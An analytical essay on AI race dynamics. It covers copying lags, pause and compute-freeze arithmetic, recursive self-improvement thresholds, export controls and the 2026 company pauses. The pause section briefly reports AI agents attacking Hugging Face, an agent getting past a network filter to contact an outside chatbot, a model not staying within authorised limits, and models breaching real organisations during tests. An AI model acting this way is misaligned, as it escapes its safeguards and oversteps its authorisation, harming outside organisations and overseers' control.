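People also take know-how with them when they change jobs, including unwritten knowledge such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, helped create ChatGPT before Meta hired him. Arbel and Tokson expect espionage to spread know-how too in a true race, because AI companies' networked data centres are easier targets than the government facilities that hold nuclear secrets.

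Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its classic form the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Training reduces

−Σ p(w) log q(w)

where *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for token *w* and *q*(*w*) is the student's. These probabilities contain more information than the teacher's chosen word, since they also show which other words it nearly chose. An outsider who pays to use a rival's model usually sees only the text, and so learns less from each answer.

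*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that predicts how well a student model will perform from the total compute and how developers divide it between teacher and student. The paper distinguishes between cases where a teacher already exists and cases where developers still have to train one. A follower that distils a leader's model needs less compute because the leader has already trained the teacher.

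The evidence that Chinese developers distil American models varies in quality. DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes, but it could have picked up both from ordinary training data, since the web contains many of ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic makes a more specific accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls, but it seems unlikely to have invented such a detailed accusation.

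The last channel is the knowledge that something works. Suppose a team has ten equally promising ideas, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. The team will need 5.5 months on average to find it. If a rival releases a product that plainly depends on that idea, the team needs one month, even if the rival explains nothing.

### o1 and R1

OpenAI's o1 is the best-known example of this last channel. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company said that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more time to think before answering, but it hid the model's raw reasoning and gave few details of the method. Researchers had long suspected that extra thinking time would give models new abilities. In Arbel and Tokson's account, o1 showed that the approach could scale, and competitors then redirected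 their efforts towards a goal they knew was reachable. Four months after the o1 preview, DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a paper on how it was trained.

DeepSeek's recipe was fairly simple. The model tried each mathematics or programming problem several times, software checked the answers, and training strengthened the attempts that did better than the group's average. Each attempt received the weight

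(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of four attempts is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. The correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. In DeepSeek's first experiment with this method, accuracy on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

DeepSeek published this training method in February 2024, seven months before o1's preview, and showed a preview of its own reasoning model in November, two months after o1's, so it was already working on the problem when o1 appeared. DeepSeek may have committed more people and chips because of o1, but nobody outside the company knows how much later R1 would have appeared without it. The case is good evidence that an advance can reach a rival within months, but much weaker evidence that the rival depended on the leader.

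The four-month lag depends on the measure. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks used in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, R1 did not fully catch up. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, an updated R1 from late May 2025 scored 142.0, just short of the 142.7 scored by the full o1, which came out in December 2024. That is a lag of about five months.

Either figure is short compared with the lag for GPT-4, which open-weight developers took more than a year to match on WeirdML, with a very large Llama model. GPT-4's advantage came largely from an expensive training run, while o1's came more from a method. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a January 2025 analysis in which R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Arbel and Tokson similarly argue that o1 shifted competition from chips and capital towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate and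 not just follow.

### How far behind the followers are

The most careful general estimate of the lag is from a May 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. A model counted as not significantly better if the open-weight model beat it in at least 5% of simulated versions of the data. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher.

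The average gap in capability was 8 index points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The frontier advances 14 to 15 points a year and so takes six to seven months to cover 8 points, which makes the stricter figure look closer to the everyday meaning of "behind". Epoch AI adds that its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models.

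Narrower tests mostly give longer lags. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared the leading open-weight model of June 2026, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with closed models on cyberattack tasks. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a shorter lag for the same model on the Artificial Analysis index.

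| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Epoch AI | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| AISI | Cyberattack tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 for earlier models) |
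| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |

The leading closed developers are closer to one another. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took first place on its index between GPT-4's release and June 2026, and their median time in first place was about seven weeks. GPT-4 led for 352 days, and no later model has led for more than 98. These figures track models, so a company that overtakes its own model counts as a change of leader. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and o1 then led for 98, so the company was in first place for more than six months. Some changes at the top were also too small to be statistically meaningful.

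The relevant lag therefore depends on which companies pause. If one company stops, its nearest rival may be only weeks behind, but if all American companies stop, the next developers are mostly Chinese and several months behind.

### Does a faster leader pull its rivals along?

Arbel and Tokson argue that each advance in AI gives competitors something to copy, so the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have comparable systems, and vice versa. They say the race metaphor gets this backwards, because a runner who speeds up in a footrace leaves the others behind.

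Arbel and Tokson name two strong counterexamples, extreme ultraviolet lithography (the printing technique behind the most advanced chips) and stealth aircraft. The leaders in both have kept their advantage for decades because it depends on factories, huge investment and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. They think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, paid access to models and job offers. But AI also depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which manufacturers use to make the most powerful training chips. Chips made with older techniques can also train large models, but they are less powerful, so a Chinese laboratory can quickly read about a method and still lack the equipment to use it at full scale.

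Their argument also needs to distinguish a lead measured in months from a lead measured in capability. Suppose followers always stay four months behind. If the leader gains 15 index points a year, its lead is 5 points. If the leader doubles its speed and the followers stay four months behind, its lead grows to 10 points. China would get any given system sooner, as Arbel and Tokson claim, but America's lead in capability would still grow. Whether speeding up is worth it to America then depends on what it could do with a 10-point lead that it couldn't do with a 5-point one.

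In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes that the company can pull the industry towards safer practices more strongly when it leads, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". This admission goes against his own interest, so it deserves some weight. He doesn't say in that passage how the acceleration works, and copying is only one possibility. A strong new model also frightens competitors and their investors into spending more, as Anthropic's Mythos reportedly did at DeepSeek.

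### When one leader pauses

Lag and copying together determine the effect of a pause, as a short derivation shows. The derivation assumes that one leader stops for *T* months and its rivals are *L* months behind, where *T* is greater than *L*. Capability is measured in months of normal progress, with the leader at 0 when it stops, so the rivals start at −*L*.

1. For the first *L* months the rivals advance at their normal pace, because they still have the leader's last model to learn from. They reach 0.
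2. For the other *T* − *L* months they have nobody to copy. If a share *c* of their pace depended on having a leader, they now move at 1 − *c*, and finish at (1 − *c*)(*T* − *L*).
3. Without the pause, the frontier would have reached *T*.

The delay to the frontier is the difference:

T − (1 − c)(T − L) = L + c(T − L)

For a pause of 12 months, the formula gives these delays in months.

| Rivals' lag | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
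|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 months (seven weeks) | 1.6 | 6.8 | 12 |
| 4 months | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 7 months | 7 | 9.5 | 12 |

If the leader pauses for less time than its rivals lag behind it, they do not overtake it, and the frontier is delayed by the whole pause, whatever the value of *c*. In the spring of 2023 no other developer was close to GPT-4, so a six-month pause by OpenAI alone might have delayed the frontier by the full six months. With rivals seven weeks behind, a six-month pause by the leader alone could delay the frontier by as little as a quarter of that time.

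The derivation assumes that progress is steady along one scale and that rivals keep their usual pace until they draw level. But they might speed up at once, because the leader's customers, staff and investors would be looking for alternatives. This would make *c* negative. If rivals four months behind move 25% faster than usual after drawing level, a 12-month pause delays the frontier by only two months. Rivals might also pause themselves, out of agreement or relief, in which case copying would explain little of the delay. The formula covers only pauses in development, not delayed releases.

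Nobody has measured *c*. The closest thing to a measurement is the ChinaTalk estimate mentioned at the start, which implies that Chinese developers would fall about seven months further behind without American advances. To get a value of *c* from that estimate, we have to assume how long the extra lag would take to build up. As an illustration, *c* would be 7/12, or about 0.6, if it took one year, and about 0.3 if it took two.

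The value of *c* almost certainly depends on who pauses. When one American company stops, the others can still copy one another, and their own researchers can find the next step. So *c* is probably low, and the delay is probably close to the few weeks that separate the companies. The history of simultaneous invention also suggests this. When all American companies stop together, Chinese developers lose most of what they copy, and both *L* and *c* are larger. A coordinated pause should therefore gain much more time than a pause by one company, even if some countries don't join.

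### When everyone's inputs grow more slowly

Instead of stopping a company, governments could limit what all companies have to work with. Developers get more capable models by using more training compute and by improving their algorithms, so that each operation achieves more. Multiplying the two growth rates gives the growth of effective compute. If compute grows 5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3 times, effective compute grows 15 times a year, and a thousandfold gain takes

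log 1000 / log 15 ≈ 2.6 years

With compute frozen at today's level, only the efficiency gains remain:

log 1000 / log 3 ≈ 6.3 years

A freeze therefore slows progress a great deal without stopping it. A limit that let compute double each year would fall in between, at about 3.9 years.

Both rates are uncertain, especially the second. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each year compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold and efficiency grows by a factor of 3 to 6. They settle on a cautious estimate of tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect estimates of efficiency growth that range from a factor of 1.5 to 10 a year. Some cover only pretraining (the first and longest stage of training), and others the whole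 process.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to a thousandfold gain, compute growing 5 times a year | Years with compute frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 3.4 | 17.0 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, frontier scale) | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| 3.5 times (whole process) | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| 6 times (Genewein and colleagues' upper figure) | 2.0 | 3.9 |
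| 10 times (whole process) | 1.8 | 3.0 |

If compute keeps growing, the disagreement hardly affects the forecast, which ranges from 1.8 to 3.4 years. If compute is frozen, the forecast ranges from 3 to 17 years. So people who agree about the near future of AI could still disagree about whether limits on chips are worthwhile.

The result can also be put in index points. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that the index rises by 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Fifteenfold growth then implies 6.5 × log 15, or nearly 18 points a year, somewhat above the 14 to 15 that Epoch has measured. With compute frozen, the estimate implies about 7 points a year. Measured this way, a freeze would slow progress by roughly 60%.

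We can use the same arithmetic to estimate how much followers gain from efficiency and copying. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. A developer with a tenth of the compute and equally good algorithms should be log 10 / log 15 of a year behind, or about ten months. Z.ai's models lag by less than that on the tests above, so it must be making up at least a few months through better methods, distillation or published ideas, although total spending is only a rough guide to the size of a training run.

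### Algorithms that need compute

In the model so far, algorithms improve at the same rate after the freeze as before. That rate is on the high side, because researchers find improvements largely by running experiments, which take compute. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. A rule that limited only the largest training runs would not limit those experiments, but a freeze on all computing would also stop them from growing.

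How much this slows algorithmic progress depends on how researchers and experiments combine. In Cunningham and colleagues' framework, each input is weighted by its share of research spending. Suppose spending is split evenly between staff and experiments, and both have been tripling every year. If experiments stop growing, the yearly gain in efficiency eventually falls from 3 times to √3, or about 1.7 times. At that rate, a thousandfold gain takes 12.6 years instead of 6.3. This assumes companies keep tripling their research staff every year, which they couldn't do for long.

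A second dependence on compute is harder to get around. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many past improvements in algorithms pay off mainly in large models. Cunningham and colleagues consider the finding conclusive and illustrate it with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. To increase capability a thousandfold from 50, developers would need about 22 times as much compute, however good their algorithms became. Real AI development is probably somewhere between this model and the simple multiplication in the table, so a freeze would most likely slow progress more than the 6.3-year figure implies.

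### Catching up after a pause

Some of the delay may disappear once a pause ends. Suppose developers freeze training compute for one year and then return to the normal growth rate. Effective compute grows threefold that year instead of fifteenfold, which leaves them short by a factor of five. Making that up at the normal rate would take log 5 / log 15 of a year, so they are about seven months behind where they would have been.

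Whether they stay seven months behind depends on what stopped. If chip factories kept working and companies kept filling their data centres, the missing factor of five in compute is available as soon as the freeze ends, and the delay shrinks to the time it takes to train the next model. If companies also stopped buying chips, growth resumes from a lower base and the seven-month delay is permanent. Safety advocates often call the first situation a compute overhang, and worry that several months of progress could arrive almost at once, leaving less time to test each model before the next.

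A pause by one leader has the same problem. If developers later recover a share *k* of the lost ground, the lasting delay is

(1 − k) × (L + c(T − L))

With a 4-month lag, a 12-month pause, and both *c* and *k* at 0.5, the frontier loses 8 months at first and 4 in the end. A leader that spends its pause on theory, data and small experiments will have a high *k*. Even a temporary delay has some value, because safety researchers keep what they learned during it. But anyone who wants a lasting delay has to restrict the accumulation of chips and research as well as the training runs that use them.

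If AI development pauses and then fully catches up, it moves faster for a while but follows the same path. A long shortage of compute might also change the path, as high fuel prices did for car makers.

### AI that helps to build AI

This arithmetic assumes that people do the research. Recursive self-improvement would change that, though definitions of it vary. Two researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, writing for METR (2026), report that some people use the term for any feedback at all, some only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for AI that improves itself with no human involvement.

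Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term in their formal work and ask whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. The condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

return to research × research gained per index point × index points gained from efficiency > 1

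- They estimate the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year.
- The last quantity is the 6.5 from before, so making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 index points.
- The middle quantity is the one nobody knows well. For the product to exceed 1 it has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15% more research productivity for each index point.

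To see how close companies are to that threshold, the authors compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. At that time, there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. That is below the threshold, and the authors think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

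At 9% per point, the product is about 0.56. A one-time 10% boost to research from outside then leads to a further 5.6%, then 3.2%, and so on, for a total of about 23% including the original boost. The feedback more than doubles the effect of the boost but then fades. If the product were above 1, each round would be larger than the last.

The result is uncertain. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year, as one of the disputed estimates has it, while research inputs triple, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% per point, which the engineers' 9% would exceed. But a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4% per point over the same distance, which falls short of the threshold under any of the estimates. METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says its researchers can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The feedback has also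 been getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

Growth could still run into limits even if the product passes 1. Suppose a training process has two steps that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only the second. Even if AI reduced that step's computing to zero, efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such limited accelerations "growth spurts". Arbel and Tokson are more sceptical and expect hardware and electricity to be the final constraints. They also argue that any advantage would be temporary, because competitors would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. The prospect of catching up is less reassuring if growth accelerates, because a lag that stays the same in months then becomes a growing gap in capability.

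Below the threshold, limits on compute and staff slow AI progress, and the feedback strengthens their effect, because a company that loses research inputs also gets weaker AI assistants. Growth fades when the inputs stop growing. Above the threshold, progress could keep accelerating even with every outside input frozen, at least until it hit a bottleneck. Preventing this would require limiting the use of AI in research, which is much harder to check than the number of chips. A pause by one company would also achieve less, because rivals whose own AI can find the next idea have less need to copy a leader.

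Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control, and Amodei wants legislation to include speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement. The main argument for acting early is that a rule that waits for visible acceleration might come too late. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one for an epidemic, and finds that it can pass 1 before any acceleration shows up in the measurements. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1. Regulators would therefore have to measure the feedback itself, which requires figures such as how much companies spend on running AI for research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that spending.

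Self-improvement could also change what AI is good at. Improving an algorithm requires skills that software can test quickly and easily, such as programming and mathematics, and a feedback loop would strengthen these skills first. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a narrow system might discover something, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, that improves AI's other skills too. Until then, AI would be speeding up and changing direction at once, solving long-standing mathematical problems quickly but still improving slowly at messier kinds of work.

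## What happened when actors tried to slow or speed AI

To find out whether an attempt to slow AI worked, we need to know what developers would have done without it. Economists usually estimate this with a comparison group: people or firms that a measure did not affect but that otherwise faced similar conditions. The effect is then

(change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group)

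Aghion and colleagues could compare car makers because fuel prices differed between their markets. This method works less well for AI, where only a few companies are at the frontier and they copy one another. If a restriction delays one developer by six months and its imitator by two, comparing them gives an effect of only four months.

### After the 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. No laboratory paused. In April Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter, which he thought lacked technical nuance. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Anthropic released Claude 2 that month, and Google released Gemini in December.

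The letter did not stop GPT-4's rivals, which spent the next year catching up. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's capability index for 352 days, so the measured frontier stood still for about twice as long as the signatories had asked, but this reflected GPT-4's unusually large initial lead rather than a pause in development.

The signatories also wanted governments to act, and several did. In November 2023 Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test models. A few days earlier President Biden had ordered developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, several times what GPT-4 is thought to have needed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The letter may have hastened these steps, but ChatGPT had already put AI on most governments' agendas, and there is no country unaware of the letter to compare them with.

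### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the best available test of whether a government can change the pace of AI development without changing its direction, because they are large, have lasted for years and apply to some developers but not others.

The original rule covered chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links. In October 2023 the government closed this loophole by dropping the test for link speed and tightening the limit on computing speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is slow at computing but has fast memory.

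| Nvidia chip | Computing speed (trillion operations a second) | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 4.0 |

Training a large model depends mostly on computing speed, while generating text for users depends heavily on memory speed. The H20 has 15% of the H100's computing speed but is often good for running finished models. From late 2023, US export rules therefore hindered Chinese developers more in training models than in serving users.

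Much of the evidence that chip export controls slowed Chinese developers comes from the developers themselves. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, and the minutes of his 2026 investor meeting record the same point. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

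The gap between the two countries is a less informative measure of the controls' effect. Chinese developers are still only six or seven months behind, but ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and so faces less wind. A weaker rider can keep up this way, so the small gap doesn't show that the controls failed. The controls also didn't keep all advanced chips out of China. DeepSeek's parent company had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the rules took effect, and the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. A stricter version of the policy might therefore have had a larger effect.

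DeepSeek's V3 model, published in December 2024, is the clearest evidence that the controls also redirected engineers' work. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, the chips with slowed links, whose speed the American rule restricted. Its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. They avoided a common way of dividing a model among chips because it needs fast links, and they designed the model so that each token went to at most four machines. In a 2025 paper, they attributed some of these choices to the H800's limits.

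The controls are harder to credit for China's wider interest in efficient models, because companies with free access to chips also moved toward them. The French company Mistral released a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023. The larger of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, or about 4%, compared with 3% for Kimi K2 and 9% for the Qwen model mentioned earlier. It also stores most of its parameters at about 4 bits. If, for example, Chinese developers cut the computing needed per token twentyfold over some period and unrestricted developers cut it tenfold, the controls would account for at most a factor of two.

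The controls therefore probably slowed Chinese developers, though copying makes it hard to tell by how much, and also changed how those developers built their models and which chips they used. If cost-efficiency counts as part of direction, the weak version of the pace-only claim, that pace can change without direction changing, fails for this kind of slowdown. But the change was mainly in method, and DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals continued to compete on the same mathematics and programming tests as American companies.

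### The company pauses of 2026

In 2026 AI companies began to stop parts of their own work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, a step it announced on 18 August. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its post "Path to Astra".

OpenAI paused more of its work in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the pause as time for safety and security work "at a real competitive cost", but does not give its length or quantify that cost. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες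 ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents. Both descriptions can be true, but the incidents make the pause a poor example of a company slowing down purely as a precaution.

Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. As with any release delay, research on the model could continue.

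In a safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Yet in August Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations, after its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured tests. In November it postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model. The pledge is therefore a poor guide to the company's behaviour, although a binding promise might have produced longer pauses, or pauses at less convenient times.

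*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports that the company will delay the model by at least six weeks. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, says no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from training and related work to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company has delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones.

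| Company and date | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Not stated |
| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
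| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work in August, so neither can serve as a comparison group for the other. The staff moves are easier to interpret. When engineers move from pretraining to security, the company changes the mix of its work as well as its speed.

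A pause in releases could slow developers elsewhere. In ChinaTalk's example, Chinese companies gain about six months of progress by following American ones. If American laboratories hold back each model for another six months, the followers lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap in capability, including unreleased models, may stay the same or grow.

### Whether a few weeks would show

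None of the public measures could reliably detect pauses this short. The Epoch index rises by 15 points a year, or about 0.3 points a week, so a complete two-week pause at the frontier would leave it about 0.6 points lower than it would otherwise have been, and a six-week pause 1.7 points lower. By comparison, Epoch's 90% interval for the average gap between open-weight models and the frontier was four points wide. New leading models typically arrive about seven weeks apart, so a two-week delay would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in release dates.

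METR's time horizon is also poorly suited to measuring the effect of these pauses. If it doubles every four months, a two-week halt lowers it by about 8% and a six-week halt by about 21%. METR's March 2026 correction changed some horizons by nearly as much. These percentages are also for a complete halt, but the companies paused only some of their work.

Public measures can also show a slowdown that is not happening. In November METR published a study of how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). Someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, but the unreleased models made that hard to defend. If a company stops releasing models but keeps training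 them, a public index will level off while capabilities inside the company keep rising.

METR's interval was so wide that its researchers could not tell whether progress had sped up by a third or tripled, even with access to Anthropic's internal information. A pause of a few weeks is a far smaller change, so its effect would be even harder to measure.

### Attempts to accelerate

The American government's main attempt to speed AI up is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race". It contains more than 90 measures, including quicker permits for data centres, more electricity, fewer regulations and more exports of American AI. The plan also includes choices about what kind of AI people should build. Officials are told to encourage open-weight models and to buy only language models they consider free of ideological bias.

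Spending on data centres has grown since then. Tom's Hardware put the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta for 2026 at about $725 billion, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. But their spending had already grown by about 70% in 2025, from roughly $240 billion in 2024, and they had planned much of the 2025 spending before the White House published anything.

As a generous upper guess, suppose that the plan caused the whole difference between 70% and 77%. Using the earlier estimate of 6.5 index points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and assuming that compute rises in line with spending, the extra growth would be worth

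6.5 × log(1.77 / 1.70) ≈ 0.3 points a year

The entire 77% increase in spending would be worth about 3.7 points, roughly a quarter of the annual gain of 14 to 15, but investors would probably have provided most of the money without the plan. Faster permits may matter more later, because data centres take years to plan and build. Researchers could then compare sites that got quicker approval with similar sites that did not.

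The companies' own evidence does not identify a single cause either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining accelerated steeply during 2026. He attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. METR thinks that AI's own work on AI research probably explains most of the acceleration at Anthropic. The causes may differ between the companies, and the estimates use different measures. In both accounts, though, the causes are mainly things that companies did, and neither gives evidence that the Action Plan contributed.

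### A speed limit on self-improvement

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, published on 18 November, the policy analyst Anton Leicht (2026) complained that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice and warned that policymakers would eventually turn to a flawed version if nobody worked out a good one. Twelve days later Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. Three concern oversight. They call for risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, and for the outside testing and embedded evaluators that he had already called for. Under his proposal, the government could block a model's internal use as well as its release.

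The other two principles are a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a rule for pacing the frontier as a whole.

Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The law would set a minimum time between generations of AI models that do AI research, without limiting the amount of computing or the number of staff.

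A simple calculation shows how such a limit works. Suppose that a new model would let a company do research *g* times as fast as its predecessor did. During a wait of *w* days, the company has to keep using the old model. In those days it does work that the new model could have done in *w*/*g* days, so the next generation arrives later by

w × (1 − 1/g)

This holds as long as the wait is shorter than the time the old model would need to finish the job.

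| Speed-up from the new model | Delay per generation, 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The more new models improve research, the more a waiting period slows AI development. This would be useful in a law against runaway growth, because regulators wouldn't need to know beforehand how much the models will help.

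Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used a much more detailed model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland projects that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model. The second assumption is generous, since Amodei's limit applies only to "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could stay below that limit by making several small improvements instead of one large one, unless the law counted them together.

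Anthropic is already trying a shorter version, in which it will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on improving capabilities during the first 14 days after training it. Lifland expects this to delay full research automation by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of rapid growth. He expects the six-week postponement of pretraining to cause a delay of only two or three days, or 5 to 7% of the six weeks, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. Research continues during the postponement, so most of the lost time can be recovered. In the terms of the previous section, *k*, the share of lost ground that developers recover, is above 0.9. But Amodei calls six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He is describing the harm to a company's competitive position, which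 can be large even when the delay to the technology is small.

Anthropic exempts work on security, alignment and safety from the speed limit once it has cleared a model for internal use. If the company trained a new frontier model every ten weeks, its best model would spend up to a fifth of that time helping only with safety. With a 60-day wait, the share would rise to 86%. The exemption therefore makes the speed limit a form of differential technological development as well as a delay. It would be the hardest part to verify. Evaluators inside a company could inspect records of which model its staff used, but they would often have to judge whether an experiment counts as safety work. For instance, a better way to find faults in training data serves both safety and capability.

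### Thresholds, and how to measure them

Amodei's proposal for pacing the frontier is less specific. A law would set capability thresholds, and companies could train or deploy a model beyond a threshold only if they made matching improvements in safety and security. OpenAI published a similar idea a few hours later, according to InfoCom. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also want limits on how far AI may surpass people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people might not be able to control something they cannot understand. They do not say who would enforce these limits.

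Any such law needs a quantity to limit, and Pachocki proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p* to each token that actually comes next, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p

A lower L is better. If L uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, e^(−L) is the typical probability the model gives to the right token. Pachocki reports values for OpenAI's models on the company's internal code, which outsiders don't have.

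| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning |
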